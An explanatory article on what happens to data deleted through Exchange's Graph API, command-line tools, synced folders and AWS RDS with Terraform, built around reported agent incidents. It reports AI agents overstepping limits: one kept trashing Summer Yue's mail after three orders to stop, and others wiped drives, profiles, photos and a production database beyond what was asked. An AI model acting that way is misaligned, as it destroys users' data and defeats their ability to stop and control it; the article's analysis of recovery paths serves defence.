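Exchange Online is the service that stores mail for organisations using Microsoft 365, and most of their staff read it in Outlook. A deleted message can end up in any of three folders:

- **Deleted Items** is where a message goes when somebody presses Delete in Outlook. It is an ordinary folder that the user can open. michev.info's *Still no good solution for cleaning deleted items via the Graph API* points out that Exchange Online does not clear it after 30 days by default, so mail can stay there for years.
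- **Deletions** is inside a hidden area named Recoverable Items. A message goes there when the user deletes it from Deleted Items. Outlook can bring it back with its Recover Deleted Items command. Microsoft gives the recovery period as 14 days, after which an administrator may still be able to help.
- **Purges** is in the same hidden area, but Outlook's recovery command does not reach it.

Exchange Web Services, Microsoft's older mail interface, had a setting that let a program choose between these outcomes, which Microsoft's *Deleting items by using EWS in Exchange* calls moving to Deleted Items, soft delete and hard delete. Graph has no such setting, so a program picks the outcome by choosing a call. To do what the Delete key does, it has to use the call that moves messages, with Deleted Items as the destination, as a Microsoft example shows.

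It is harder to establish what Graph's ordinary delete call does. Microsoft says it deletes a message but does not name the folder where the message goes. Several other sources suggest that it goes to Deletions. In *delete email by java code using Graph API* (2022), an anonymous developer complained that messages deleted through Graph went to the recoverable items instead of Deleted Items. Matyska, in *Migrating from EWS to Microsoft Graph*, a guide from a company that sells software for connecting to mail servers, calls the request a soft delete. In *Microsoft graph mail delete action(soft delete or hard delete)*, Nagarjuna11 (2026) asked about a Google security product that uses the call, and a Google employee replied that it was a soft delete with the same effect as moving the message to Deletions.

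An administrator's post, *We're seeing and issue with Microsoft 365 email accounts with Microsoft Graph*, seems to contradict this. It describes a help-desk program that turns emails into support tickets and then deletes the emails. According to the post, processed mail went to Deleted Items when the program used the older interface, but disappeared from the mailbox completely when it used Graph. The administrator called this a hard delete, but the program may have made either call, because a message in Deletions also disappears from every folder that Outlook normally shows, and the post doesn't mention a search of Recoverable Items.

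So an ordinary Graph deletion almost certainly leaves a copy that the user can restore, but not in Deleted Items, where the user will look first. A receptionist who finds nothing there may conclude that the agent has destroyed the practice's mail and let the 14-day recovery period run out. The problem can also appear without any change to an agent's instructions, because companies have been moving their mail tools to Graph ahead of the older interface's retirement, which Microsoft scheduled to start in October 2026. A tool that used to put deleted mail in Deleted Items may now bypass that folder.

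### Permanent deletion in Exchange

Microsoft (2025) announced a permanentDelete call in Graph on 1 April of that year for messages, events and contacts, and for the folders and calendars that contain them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* says many administrators may have missed the news because Microsoft published it on a blog for developers. The michev.info article, written as the retirement of the older interface approached, still lists "No hard-delete" among Graph's shortcomings, although it mentions that moving a message to Purges has the same effect.

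The new call moves a message to Purges. According to Microsoft's *Remove-MgBetaUserMessagePermanent*, mail programs such as Outlook cannot open the message there, and the Mail.ReadWrite scope is enough to make the call. That scope also covers ordinary deletion and many everyday jobs, such as filing messages in folders. Gmail users can let an agent sort their mail without letting it delete messages permanently, but Exchange users can't do so with this scope. Microsoft's *Remove-MgBetaUserMailFolderPermanent* shows that a single request with the same scope can remove a whole mail folder and its contents.

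Office 365 for IT Pros tried the call on a newsletter subscription message. Graph showed no confirmation prompt and didn't report that the deletion had worked. The writer could confirm it only by finding the message in Purges with a specialist tool. According to the article, users can't retrieve such a message with Outlook's recovery command, and Get-RecoverableItems, which administrators use to find recoverable items, doesn't help either. For mail in Deletions, administrators can use Get-RecoverableItems to check that an item exists and then restore it with Restore-RecoverableItems, as in an example in Microsoft's *Recover deleted messages in a user's mailbox in Exchange Online*.

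The sources differ on how long the message stays in Purges. Office 365 for IT Pros says that Exchange's clean-up program removes it the next time it processes the mailbox, while Microsoft says it disappears "after a set period of time". Microsoft is probably right, since an earlier Office 365 for IT Pros article, *How to Report the Information Stored in Recoverable Items* (2024), also describes items staying there until a recovery period ends. The site's experiment doesn't settle the question, because the test mailbox had 2,543 items in a folder that Exchange uses for mail under a legal or retention hold. The difference matters little to the user, because neither source describes a way for them to reach the message.

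Programmers can make the permanent call by accident. In Matyska's guide, the example code for deleting a message sets "permanent" to true. Anyone who copies it, or has a coding agent copy it, will send mail to Purges without choosing to.

### Retention settings and legal holds

Organisations often must keep mail that their staff want to delete. An administrator can lengthen the recovery period for Deletions from 14 to 30 days, apply a retention policy that keeps mail for a fixed time, or place a mailbox on litigation hold, which preserves its contents for a legal case. Retention policies and holds can allow the organisation, though not necessarily the user, to recover permanently deleted mail.

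If a hold covers a message, permanentDelete still moves it to Purges, but the clean-up program leaves it there until the hold ends. A hold can keep a message indefinitely, according to Microsoft's *Delete items in the Recoverable Items folder of cloud-based mailboxes on hold*. A reply to Reddy (2026) on Microsoft's forum explains that Exchange may not remove held mail even if a user or an administrator has hard-deleted it. This protection can use a lot of storage. Reddy's mailbox had almost 100 gigabytes of such mail.

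An agent with an ordinary token cannot easily get round a hold. *Can you delete mailbox items on hold via the Graph API?*, on michev.info, describes an attempt to delete a held message from Purges through Graph, which rejected the request as forbidden. This was one attempt on one message, and the article mentions a bug in Outlook's web version that had let users bypass holds about seven years earlier. Still, the result suggests that under a hold, the credential that deleted an item cannot also destroy the copy, which is the recovery condition most often missing from an agent's deletions.

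The user can't open the folder where held messages are kept, so someone with permission to run a compliance search has to find the message and export it. Large organisations have people who can do this, but a veterinary practice with six staff may not, and it may never have set up a hold. Setting one up after the clean-up program has removed the message will not bring it back.

Administrators can also override retention. Microsoft documents a procedure for removing held mail, for example after somebody forwards sensitive information by mistake. For files, Microsoft's *Hard delete OneDrive and SharePoint files with priority cleanup workflow* (2026) describes a new feature that lets administrators permanently delete chosen content despite a retention policy. The feature is in preview from August 2026, with general release planned for early December. An agent with an ordinary file token could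 not use it. An administrator has to set it up first, and a second administrator, responsible for legal searches, has to approve the deletion.

### The calls compared

The table describes what happens when no retention policy or hold applies. "Not the user" means that only an administrator or the provider might have a copy.

| Call | Where the item goes | Who can restore it | For how long | Scope |
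|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive: files.update with trashed=true | Trash | The owner, for personal files | 30 days | "drive" is enough |
| Drive: files.delete | Skips the trash | Not the user | – | "drive" is enough |
| Drive: files.emptyTrash | Leaves the trash permanently | Not the user | – | "drive" |
| OneDrive and SharePoint: delete | Recycle bin | The user | Normally 93 days for work accounts, 30 for personal ones | Files.ReadWrite |
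| OneDrive and SharePoint: permanentDelete | Skips the recycle bin | Not the user | – | Files.ReadWrite |
| OneNote: delete page | Skips the deleted notes, on the latest evidence | Not the user | – | Notes.ReadWrite |
| Dropbox: delete_v2 | Deleted Files | The user, or a program with the same scope | At least 30 days | files.content.write |
| Dropbox: permanently_delete | Leaves Deleted Files permanently | Not the user | – | files.permanent_delete, for business teams only |
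| Gmail: messages.trash | Trash | The user | 30 days | gmail.modify |
| Gmail: messages.delete and batchDelete | Skips the trash | Not the user | – | Full mailbox |
| Exchange: move to Deleted Items | Deleted Items | The user | No limit by default | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Exchange: delete | Almost certainly Deletions | The user, with Outlook's recovery command, or an administrator | 14 days by default | Mail.ReadWrite |
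| Exchange: permanentDelete | Purges | Not the user; perhaps an administrator with a compliance search | Until the clean-up program removes it | Mail.ReadWrite |

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, an agent began clearing the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, while she told it to stop. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes the screenshot she published. Yue had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

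The screenshot shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then ordering it three times in the next three minutes to stop. The agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

The commands in the screenshot suggest that the agent moved Yue's mail to the trash rather than permanently deleting it, although Yue herself used the word "deleting" and the story spread that way. In a comment beside one command, the agent described a "nuclear option" to "trash EVERYTHING" older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. If the commands did what the comment described, the mail went to Gmail's trash, and Yue had 30 days to restore it. The comment is good evidence but not proof, because an agent can describe a command inaccurately, and in another comment the agent wrote of finding the remaining old mail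 to "nuke it".

No published account appears to establish whether Yue restored the messages or needed to. She noticed at once and controlled the account, so she could probably have recovered nearly all of the mail if it was in the trash. Separating it from the messages she had trashed on purpose might still have taken a while.

Yue's agent failed seriously, whatever happened to the mail. It lost an explicit instruction to wait and then ignored several orders to stop, and an agent that behaves this way could as easily send mail as delete it. But the behaviour doesn't determine whether a loss is permanent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database made one call in nine seconds, and its owner could not reverse it. Yue's agent ran commands for several minutes, probably using a call that she could reverse. In a work account on Exchange, an agent making the same mistake with a Mail.ReadWrite token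 could have sent the same messages to Purges.

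## Files on a computer: commands that skip the recycle bin

When a person deletes a file from a computer's own disk using Explorer on Windows or Finder on a Mac, the file goes to the recycle bin or the Trash. An agent usually works at the command line, where the standard delete commands remove files immediately. No administrator or provider has a second copy unless somebody arranged for one. Agents have emptied home folders and whole drives with these commands, and the people who got their files back mostly recovered them from a synced cloud folder.

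### Explorer, Finder and the delete commands

Explorer and Finder move a deleted file to the bin, so it normally stays on the disk until somebody empties the bin. Windows also discards the oldest items when the bin reaches its size limit, and both systems have a setting that clears old items automatically. People can also bypass the bin. Pressing Shift+Delete in Explorer skips it, and deleting a file from a USB stick or a network drive usually does too.

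Commands can delete files without moving them to the recycle bin or trash. On a Mac or a Linux machine, `rm` removes a file's name from its folder, and the system then treats the space as free. Windows has two shells, which are programs that run typed commands. In the older one, cmd.exe, the command to remove a folder is `rmdir`, or `rd` for short. In the newer one, PowerShell, it is `Remove-Item`. Each command has options to delete everything inside a folder and to skip confirmation prompts.

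| Action | What it removes | Asks first | Goes to the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete in Explorer, Move to Trash in Finder | The selected items | Usually not | Yes |
| `rm -rf` (Mac, Linux) | A folder and everything in it | No | No |
| `rmdir /s /q` (cmd.exe) | A folder and everything in it | No | No |
| `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force` (PowerShell) | A folder and everything in it, including hidden and read-only files | No | No |

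Agents have a practical reason to choose the forms that don't ask for confirmation, since an unattended command would be left waiting for an answer. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about its coding agent, one user was surprised to find no way to make Codex use the recycle bin. Windows and macOS let programs send files there, but the agent, or whoever sets it up, has to choose a command that does so.

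### Undelete programs and solid-state drives

On a traditional hard disk, deleting a file frees its space but leaves the contents in place until new data overwrites them. Recovery programs such as Recuva and PhotoRec search the free space for this leftover data. Cursor's staff have recommended such programs to several users who lost files, and told them to stop writing to the affected drive.

Most laptops now have solid-state drives, where recovering deleted files seldom works. A solid-state drive has to erase a whole block of memory before it can write over old data. Erasing is slow, so Windows and macOS send the drive a TRIM command listing the space that deleted files occupied, which lets it clear blocks in advance. The drive then treats that space as empty and usually returns zeros to any program that reads it, even if it has not yet physically erased the memory. The system normally sends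 TRIM soon after a deletion, so a recovery program started ten minutes later will generally find nothing.

Deleted files can sometimes still be recovered, because many USB sticks and some external drives don't support TRIM, and many Linux systems send it once a week instead of after each deletion. A recovery program is worth trying when the files matter, but it is unreliable.

None of the Cursor replies mentions TRIM. In *Agent wiped D*, an employee told a user who had lost about 80 gigabytes that the data often stays on the disk until something overwrites it. The user later wrote that the data could not be recovered. Nobody in the thread said what kind of drive it was, so TRIM is a likely but not certain explanation.

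System Restore, a Windows feature, returns system files and settings to an earlier state. It doesn't affect personal documents, so it can't recover a deleted folder of them.

### How a misread quotation mark can empty a drive

The Cursor user lost 80 gigabytes after asking the agent, which had built a desktop app, to delete the files it had downloaded for the job. Windows blocked the deletion because the app was still running, and it generally won't delete a file that a program has open. The agent then tried a different command, starting cmd.exe from inside PowerShell, and emptied the whole D: drive.

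*Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data* describes a similar sequence. A user asked the agent to remove one subfolder of a project. The agent tried `Remove-Item`, then `rmdir` through cmd.exe. Afterwards, most of the user's profile was gone, including the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders and the project itself. Both accounts come from the users themselves, and the second user describes the steps as approximate.

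The two shells follow different rules for quotation marks and backslashes. A Codex user posted an exact command of this kind in *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, which makes it possible to follow the fault through:

1. The agent wants to delete a small test folder named "qa,comma". It writes `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""`, which tells PowerShell to start cmd.exe and give it the command inside the outer quotation marks. The agent puts a backslash before each inner quotation mark because in many programming languages this shows that the mark is part of the text.
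2. PowerShell gives the backslash no such meaning. It takes the first inner quotation mark as the end of the text. What it passes on is `rmdir /s /q \`, with the remains of the folder's name as separate items afterwards.
3. In cmd.exe, a backslash on its own means the top level of the current drive, so `rmdir` starts there.
4. The `/s` option extends the deletion to every folder below, and `/q` suppresses the question that might have stopped it.

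A Cursor employee gave the same explanation in general terms, called the problem a known class of bugs on Windows, and linked to three similar reports. The employee who answered the D: drive report thought it sounded like the same bug.

The Codex user guessed that the command's target had become the current folder instead of the top of the drive, because the project folder still existed but was almost empty. The post mentions no losses elsewhere on the drive, so the fault may not always reach that far. But the command timed out after about 14 seconds, which may have cut a larger deletion short. An OpenAI employee said the company had seen similar reports and would investigate.

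In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, describes telling the agent on 21 July 2026 to stop a failed download job, delete that session's working folders and start again. The user quotes a later message in which the agent says that it ran the collapsed command `rmdir /s /q \` and that Windows interpreted this as an instruction to delete the root of the C: drive. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but readers can check this command against the rules of cmd.exe, and it would do what the user describes.

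The message also said the files were "still physically magnetic on your hard drive". That may be wrong for a Windows 11 laptop, which probably has a solid-state drive. The user's first post said that decades of files were beyond recovery. But a follow-up said that the vast majority had been syncing to the cloud and that most of the work had been recovered, though Windows had to be completely reinstalled.

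Other users in the thread said that Antigravity asks before it runs a command and that anyone who automates the approvals is responsible for the result. The user first wrote that the command ran without confirmation, then described how people get used to clicking "approve" after months of harmless requests. It isn't clear whether anyone approved this command. Even when someone does review a command, they might not catch the quoting fault. A person asked to approve the Codex command would have seen the right folder's name in it, and would have had to know how PowerShell treats a backslash to spot the danger.

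A better warning sign is how long the deletion runs. Deleting a small folder takes an instant, so a deletion that keeps running is probably deleting something else. In Saw_Moe's post *Claude deleted my one week work!*, the agent reported that its `rd /s /q` command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed a web app's source code. The agent meant to delete a folder with square brackets in its name. PowerShell can read square brackets as a search pattern, which may be why the agent used cmd.exe, although Saw_Moe doesn't say so.

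File locks and permissions determine what survives. On the D: drive, folders belonging to running programs such as Steam survived. On a C: drive, an agent without administrator rights can't delete most of Windows, so the losses are in the user's own folders. This roughly matches what the person who lost a profile described.

Cursor's staff have given conflicting accounts of whether the agent can leave its project folder. In the D: drive thread, an employee said that opening Cursor in a project folder limits the agent to that folder. But that user's workspace was already a subfolder of D:, and the deletion went well beyond it. The employee who described the known bugs said that Cursor has a filesystem sandbox, which keeps commands inside permitted folders, on macOS and Linux but not on Windows. Neither reply has a visible date, but the second fits the losses better.

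### A test copy that led back to the original

In September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to the project's developer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* is based on the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

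The cause was a junction, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place also appear in another. A junction behaves like the folder itself, unlike a desktop shortcut, which is a small file that a person clicks to go somewhere else. If `test\data` is a junction to `live\data`, a program that lists the contents of `test\data` gets the live files, and a program that deletes those contents deletes the live files. Developers use junctions to build a working copy of a project without duplicating everything in it.

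The developer had asked the agent to refresh such a copy. The project was software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions. The agent's script followed them and deleted files in the folders they pointed to, but left the junctions in place, whereas a safe script would have removed each junction without touching its target.

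The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old copy, so about one deletion in eight was intended. The script deleted about 540 files a second, so a developer who was watching and stopped it after ten seconds could still have lost thousands.

A simple check on the path would probably not have caught this, because every file the script deleted had a path that began with the name of the test copy. The check has to find where each folder really is on the disk, and it must not follow links. The Codex user who posted the quoting fault recommends this for all recursive deletions, along with rejecting any target that is really the top of a drive or the project folder itself.

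The deletion also affected the project's `.git` folder, where Git keeps the history that many developers use to undo mistakes. Git puts this folder inside the project by default, so a command that deletes the project also deletes its history. The command can't delete a copy on a remote service such as GitHub, but the developer admitted to not having an up-to-date one. Antipov describes the local history as damaged, while SC Media UK calls it unrecoverable.

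After the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. The message was honest and prompt, but it came too late to save the files. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can touch, but Antipov points out that on Windows it works only under WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

### The right command on the wrong folder

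Some agents have deleted the wrong files with commands that ran as written and involved no odd quoting or hidden links. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another loss to a "variable collision", which presumably means a script used one name for two paths.

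People can also blame an agent for a deletion it did not make. One post in the Codex thread describes a Mac whose Documents folder lost its contents on 22 September 2026, the day the Codex app was first installed. The log showed no delete command aimed at that folder. The Trash had changed five seconds before the app created its own folder and before the agent ran any command. The poster suspected the app's setup, not the agent. Most forum reports don't include a log, so nobody can check them this way. A collection of complaints also can't show how often any of these faults occurs.

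### What happens in a synced folder

Dropbox, OneDrive and iCloud Drive can keep a folder on a computer identical to a copy in the cloud. When a file disappears from the folder, a sync program on the computer reports a deletion, and the service removes the file from the cloud copy and from every other computer that shares it. The program reports the same deletion whether a person dragged the file to the Trash or `rm` destroyed it.

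Syncing spreads a deletion from the computer to the cloud, which is why a synced folder is not a backup. It can also make the data recoverable. The cloud service applies its own deletion rules and normally keeps deleted files for a while, so a hard delete on the disk becomes a soft delete in the cloud.

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, got 15 years of family photos back this way. The AI Incident Database's *Nick Davidov* page dates the incident to 7 February 2026. Davidov had asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, to organise his wife's desktop, and had let it delete temporary Office files. The agent explained that its script had run `rm -rf` on what it took to be a separate empty folder, but the folder held the photos, according to a screenshot Davidov published and Landymore quotes in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*.

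Plain `rmdir` would have prevented this. On a Mac, it removes a folder only if the folder is empty and otherwise reports an error. An agent that believes a folder is empty can use it safely, because if the agent is wrong, the files stay where they are.

Davidov found nothing in the computer's Trash or in iCloud. iCloud had already copied the deletion, and there was no backup from Time Machine, Apple's backup program, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, a summary of other reports. He then called Apple support, which directed him to a feature that restores files deleted from iCloud Drive within the past 30 days. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the loss at more than 15,000 photos, and Particle.news mentions tens of thousands of restored items. Landymore describes the feature as restoring an earlier backup, but the other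 two accounts describe it as recovering deleted files, which fits the 30-day limit better.

The photos were recoverable, but Davidov nearly missed them because they were not in the two places he checked. Someone who stopped looking there would have let the 30-day recovery period run out.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had an easier recovery in November 2026. He asked Claude to update the page numbers in old constitutional law notes and went to lunch. While he was at lunch, the agent deleted a year of class notes and the syllabus for the current term. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story as a public service announcement.

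IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a Chinese report based on Baude's post of 6 November and its screenshot, describes how Claude told Baude about the deletion before Baude had noticed it. Claude named the missing syllabus and the group of notes, said it had not yet restored them, and asked whether Baude could get them back from Dropbox or wanted it to try. All of the deleted files were recovered.

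A message like that makes it much more likely that somebody notices the loss in time and knows what to look for. The agents in the Davidov and 48,000-file cases also reported their mistakes. That is encouraging, but these are the cases people heard about. If an agent deletes a folder without reporting it, the owner may not find out until they need the files, and may never connect the loss with the agent.

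### Where that protection ends

The retention period starts when the sync program reports the deletion. For personal accounts it is typically about 30 days, which was long enough for a syllabus in the middle of a term but might not be for old family photos.

Only synced folders have this protection, and people are often unsure which folders are synced. The Cursor user who lost a Windows profile had OneDrive but could not recover the files from its recycle bin. The post doesn't identify which folders had been syncing. OneDrive's standard backup covers folders such as Desktop and Documents but not Downloads, and users have to turn it on for each folder. Developers often keep their code out of synced folders because sync programs work poorly with thousands of small, constantly changing files. A second drive such as D: is usually not synced either.

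At the veterinary practice, the receptionist's Documents folder might sync while the X-ray machine saves its images to a D: drive that isn't synced or backed up. If an agent clears both, the practice can recover the invoices in the Documents folder but not the X-rays.

Even in a synced folder, a file created minutes before the deletion may not have finished uploading to the cloud. If the agent overwrote a file instead of deleting it, only an earlier version saved in the cloud will help. Many sync programs also save disk space by keeping some files only in the cloud and showing a placeholder on the computer. Deleting the placeholder deletes the cloud file and leaves nothing on the local disk for an undelete program to find.

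Syncing between a person's own machines needs the same care. One user in the Codex thread recovered lost projects from a NAS (a storage box on the home network) and from Syncthing, which copies folders directly between devices. Syncthing also passes on deletions, and it keeps the deleted files only if the user has turned on versioning, which is off by default. The user doesn't say whether the files came from saved versions or from a copy that the deletion had not yet reached.

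All of this assumes the agent can delete files on the computer but not in the cloud account. An agent that also holds a token for the service can use the service's own delete calls, some of which skip the trash. Even without a token, an agent that can operate a browser in which the user is signed in to Dropbox or iCloud can open the page of deleted files and erase them permanently. Claude offered to try to restore Baude's files itself. If it had done so through the Dropbox website, it would have used a page that also has the button for permanently deleting them.

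## Databases, stored versions and infrastructure: when backups go with the original

A database rented from a cloud provider usually comes with automatic backups, and its owners tend to count on them. But providers often tie those backups to the database, so one API call can delete both. On Amazon's database service, a call that deletes a database also deletes its automatic backups unless it includes an option to keep them.

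### Which backups survive on Amazon RDS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out databases through its Relational Database Service (RDS). AWS maintains the machines and the database software, and the customer supplies the data.

RDS makes automated backups every day and keeps them for a retention period that the customer sets. The customer can use them to restore the database to a chosen moment within that period. RDS makes a manual snapshot only when a person or program requests one, and keeps it until somebody deletes it. Manual snapshots are often old because somebody has to remember to make them.

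A program deletes a database with a call described in AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Two of its parameters determine what is left afterwards:

- **SkipFinalSnapshot** is off by default, so RDS makes one last snapshot before it deletes the database. The caller has to supply a name for that snapshot or turn the parameter on.
- **DeleteAutomatedBackups** is on by default. Unless the caller turns it off, RDS removes the automated backups immediately after it deletes the database.

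This gives four combinations:

| Final snapshot | Automated backups | What the customer can restore from |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Kept | The final snapshot, the automated backups until their retention period ends, and any earlier manual snapshots |
| Named | Deleted (the default) | The final snapshot and any earlier manual snapshots |
| Skipped | Kept | The automated backups until their retention period ends, and any earlier manual snapshots |
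| Skipped | Deleted (the default) | Earlier manual snapshots only |

An agent can easily produce the outcome in the last row. RDS rejects a request that contains only the database's name, and the quickest fix is to turn on SkipFinalSnapshot. AWS's sample request turns it on and has no setting for automated backups, so an agent that copies the sample leaves only the manual snapshots, if there are any. RDS also can't make a final snapshot of a failed database, so an agent deleting one has to skip the snapshot.

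Two other kinds of copy can survive, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. RDS keeps automated backups that the customer has replicated to another AWS region, whatever the delete call specifies. It also turns each read replica (a live copy that helps answer queries) in the same region as the deleted database into an independent database.

Further calls can delete the surviving copies. AWS charges for retained backups and snapshots, so an agent told to cut costs might remove them. An agent can also delete backups without deleting the database. According to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, setting the retention period to 0 days turns off automated backups and deletes all the existing ones. AWS strongly discourages this, but mentions that somebody might want to do it temporarily while loading large amounts of data. An agent running a large import could make that change, and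 the database would keep working normally without any automated backups.

### What the console asks and the API does not

A person deleting a database in the console, AWS's web dashboard, sees options to create a final snapshot and to retain the automated backups, and then has to type "delete me". The API doesn't require this typed confirmation. It also has no prompt about automated backups, so a caller who doesn't know about the parameter that controls them gets the default.

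Whether a database is protected from deletion can also depend on how it was created. RDS won't delete a database while its deletion protection setting is on, however the request is made. AWS turns the setting on by default for databases created in the console. In Terraform, a tool many companies use to create databases, it is off by default, according to a copy of the documentation published by OpenFabr.

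AWS says that nobody can cancel a deletion once it has begun, and that automated backups deleted with a database can't be recovered. This is a hard delete for the customer, even though AWS's guide tells customers who delete a database by mistake to contact AWS Support immediately because recovery "might be possible for up to six days".

### Terraform and its state file

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, creates and removes cloud systems to match configuration files, in which the user lists the servers, networks and databases that should exist. The command `terraform plan` shows the changes needed to match the list, and `terraform apply` makes them.

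To work this out, Terraform needs a record of what it has already created. It keeps this record in a state file, which links each name in the configuration to a real object, such as a server with a particular ID. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes had no state file and relied on labels attached to the objects, but many objects can't carry labels. By default, the state file sits in the folder where the user ran Terraform, but HashiCorp recommends a shared online copy for teams.

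The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state and nothing outside it, according to HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*. Suppose the veterinary practice's IT contractor uses Terraform to run one server and one database. With the right state file, `terraform destroy` deletes both. With an empty state file, the same command in the same folder deletes nothing, and `terraform apply` creates a second server and a second database beside the originals.

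Before it deletes anything, Terraform lists what it will remove, shows the warning "There is no undo" and waits for the user to type "yes". The `-auto-approve` option skips this confirmation. According to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, users can run `terraform plan -destroy` to see the list without deleting anything. HashiCorp also says that if someone removes a database from the configuration files, the next `terraform apply` deletes the real database, even though nobody typed "destroy".

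When Terraform deletes an RDS database, it also deletes the automated backups by default, as the API does. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer calls this "surprising" and asks for a safer setting in GitLab's own toolkit. The engineer worries that users would find out when they needed the backups they thought they had.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On the night of Thursday 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives a timeline and takes the blame. The deletion came about in five steps:

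1. Grigorev wanted to host a second website on AWS and added it to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform. The agent advised keeping the two separate. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. At about 10 pm, the agent ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create them all again. Grigorev noticed the long list and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
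3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's command line. Meanwhile he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from the old computer, including its state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it could not finish the job that way and would run `terraform destroy`. It reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this logical and let it continue. The state file now described the production systems, and Terraform deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers.

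In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had explicitly told the agent not to touch production. He also says he was running it in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the first `terraform apply` had started while he was still wondering why the plan listed about 100 new items instead of five or six.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates but not the loss of the originals. If the agent had run `terraform destroy` with the new computer's own state file, it would almost certainly have removed only duplicates. The agent's argument for using Terraform was sound until it unpacked the archive containing the correct state file, which made the command dangerous. Neither the agent nor Grigorev checked the list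 of what Terraform was about to delete.

Grigorev wasn't alarmed at first, because RDS made a backup at 2 am every night. Then he found no snapshots in the console. The event log listed that day's backup, but clicking on the entry opened nothing. AWS Support later confirmed that the request was to delete everything. Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he told Rootly it was "completely new information" to him that deleting a managed database also deletes its backups.

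Grigorev opened a support ticket at around midnight, then moved to a support plan with a promised one-hour response time, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS answered his new ticket in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that did not appear in his account. The support engineer could not restore it and passed the case to an internal team. The snapshot appeared in the console about 24 hours after the deletion, and Grigorev rebuilt the database from it. The table that holds students' answers contained 1,943,200 rows, and all the homework assignments were visible again.

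That count shows most of the data came back, but Grigorev gives no figure from before the deletion to compare it with. If AWS restored the snapshot from 2 am on Thursday, the restored data would lack anything students submitted in the roughly 21 hours before the deletion, although he doesn't mention a gap.

As in the PocketOS case, only the provider could restore the surviving copy. Grigorev now says AWS keeps a backup even after the customer deletes it. His case supports this, but AWS says only that recovery might be possible, and he reported the loss within about an hour.

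### The same loss without an agent

A post on re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, describes a very similar deletion and doesn't mention AI. In *Accidentally destroyed prod RDS via mis-configured Terraform*, an anonymous developer describes running `terraform apply` on a production system, apparently in July 2025, with `-auto-approve`, an option all of the company's deployment scripts used. Terraform's plan listed two things to destroy, including the production database, but Terraform ran it without waiting for anyone to read it. It deleted the database, then failed to create a replacement because the password contained an invalid character. It also tried to delete some storage buckets, which survived because they weren't empty.

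The company had set the retention period for automated backups to 0 days, so there were none. Its Terraform configuration also set RDS to skip the final snapshot. The only copy left was a manual snapshot from 6 March 2025. It restored without trouble, but four months of data were missing.

The developer blames a configuration inherited from a predecessor, in which development, staging and production shared one state file. According to the post, Terraform therefore treated production as a fresh installation. This can't be the whole explanation, because with an empty state Terraform would have had nothing to destroy. The shared file may have recorded the database with another environment's settings, which could have led Terraform to replace it.

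Two people replied that the data was gone, and one added that AWS keeps no hidden backups. Grigorev's recovery shows that it sometimes does. But Grigorev had automated backups until the deletion, while this company had turned them off, so AWS may have had nothing to keep. The developer had not yet opened a support ticket, and the thread doesn't show whether one would have helped.

An agent can make such a deletion more likely. Grigorev told Rootly that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked his production state into that folder and then run `terraform destroy`. But the backups would have disappeared no matter who ran the command, because keeping them depended on settings that somebody had chosen or left unchanged long before.

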